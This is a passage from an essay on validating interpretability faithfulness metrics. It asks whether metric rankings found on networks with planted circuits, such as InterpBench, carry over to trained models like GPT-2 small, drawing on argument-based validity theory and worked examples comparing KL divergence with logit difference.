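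Even if every method does better on a built network than on a trained one, the ranking of methods can differ between the two. Suppose method A scores 0.9 on the built network and 0.4 on the trained one, while method B scores 0.7 and 0.6. Someone choosing by the built network's scores would pick A, although B does better on the trained network.

The aflatoxin researchers had better grounds for a similar argument because they relied on a measurement at a relevant stage, not a general belief that rats are hardier. They found that the poison damaged DNA less in rats than in human cells, which suggests that the cancer risk in people is at least as high as in rats. Trott adds that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in live animals, so the setting may explain some of the difference. For EAP, the corresponding measurement is the size of the gradients in both networks.

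### Stating the assumptions

Psychologists and educational researchers have a general method for deciding what a test score supports. Michael Kane's argument-based account (2013) treats validity as a property of a conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test. A reading test may support the conclusion that a child reads well for their age but not that they will enjoy novels. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this account to machine learning. They write

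M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion. The measurements alone rarely imply I, so a researcher has to state A and give evidence for it.

They divide the path to a conclusion into steps, each with its own assumptions. The table applies four of their steps to a faithfulness metric that has ranked explanations correctly on built networks.

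| Step | Conclusion | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It will do so on other networks built the same way | The test networks were numerous and independent, and nobody tuned the metric on them |
| Extrapolation | It will do so on networks made in other ways, including ordinary ones | The differences between the networks don't affect the ranking |
| Conceptualization | It measures faithfulness | The planted mechanism is the right answer to the question the explanation addresses |
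| Decision | People should use it to choose explanations | Its highest-ranked explanations serve their purpose |

Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, which can't be crossed if even one span fails. More data can strengthen the generalization step but not the conceptualization step. For example, if a user cares about constant signals and the planted circuit omits them, adding more test networks won't help.

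Freiesleben and Zezulka's example is ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that computer vision researchers used for years to measure progress. When other researchers collected new photographs in the same way, models did 11 to 14 percent worse on them, but the ranking of the models stayed the same, and it largely held on other image collections too. ImageNet scores therefore support conclusions about which model is better, but not about how often a model will be right on other images.

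ImageNet's rankings held up on new photographs, which is encouraging for metrics because people mostly use them to rank explanations. But that check relied on people labeling the photographs. Nobody can label the true circuits of a new language model, so the last part of the extrapolation has to rest on comparing relevant features of the networks. Rankings can also change, as the order of training methods did in the Lottery.

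### Varying the construction

Combined with Steel's method, this account suggests a procedure for testing whether a result carries over:

1. State the claim precisely, including the type of explanation, the kind of model and the metrics compared.
2. List the differences between the test networks and the target that could reverse the claim.
3. Build networks that vary along each difference, keeping the strength of the behavior constant.
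4. Report whether the ranking of metrics survives, and limit the claim to the conditions where it does.

Suppose a researcher compares two metrics on InterpBench, using resampling for both, and finds that Kullback–Leibler divergence identifies the more accurate of two circuits more often than logit difference does. They want to know whether this also holds for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

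A difference in confidence between the networks could reverse the result. If a network chooses between two names with a logit difference of 10 and a circuit achieves only 5, the circuit has lost half of the logit difference. The divergence is just 0.006, however, because both values put the probability of the right name above 99 percent. If the full network's logit difference is 2 and the circuit's is 1, the proportional loss is the same but the divergence is 0.067, about ten times larger. Divergence may therefore fail to reveal circuit faults in very confident networks that it would reveal in less confident ones.

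The researcher could stop training the InterpBench networks at several levels of confidence and repeat the comparison at each. They can easily measure GPT-2's confidence on these prompts without knowing its circuit. If it falls within the range tested, they can look up which metric did better at that level. Otherwise, they need to test more networks or make a more modest claim.

The number of tasks also matters, because replacing a signal in a network that performs many tasks may disturb other features that share the same directions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that future work put many circuits into each network. Comparing networks with one, five and twenty circuits would show whether the ranking changes as tasks are added. A steady trend would be better evidence than a single result, but it wouldn't show what happens with the thousands of tasks in a language model.

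Szablewski and colleagues recommend that researchers who plant behaviors in models vary the training objective, the data mixture and the base model, and include students of DPO-trained teachers as hard cases. They also recommend reporting how often each model shows its planted behavior, since few existing benchmarks hold that rate constant.

Testing only a few variations can make a result look more stable than it is. If two metrics were equally good and which one did better on each network were random, the same metric would win on all three of three networks a quarter of the time, and on all six of six about 3 percent of the time. Networks that share a training method are not independent, so the real chance of a misleading streak is higher. Small samples can also make a result look less stable than it is, which may have happened with SCR's changing correlations, since each came from only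 five SAEs.

A reversal is still useful if the researcher can find its cause. For example, if divergence does better below a certain level of confidence and logit difference does better above it, the researcher can measure GPT-2's confidence and choose between the metrics accordingly. A reversal between conversation-trained and document-trained models is harder to use, because an ordinary model's behavior comes from neither kind of training. The researcher would have to find a measurable property that separates the two groups, such as the strength of the traces in their activations, and then check which group the ordinary model resembles. Testing variations can't rule out a difference that nobody has thought of, so even a claim that holds across all of them depends on how complete the list in step 2 is.
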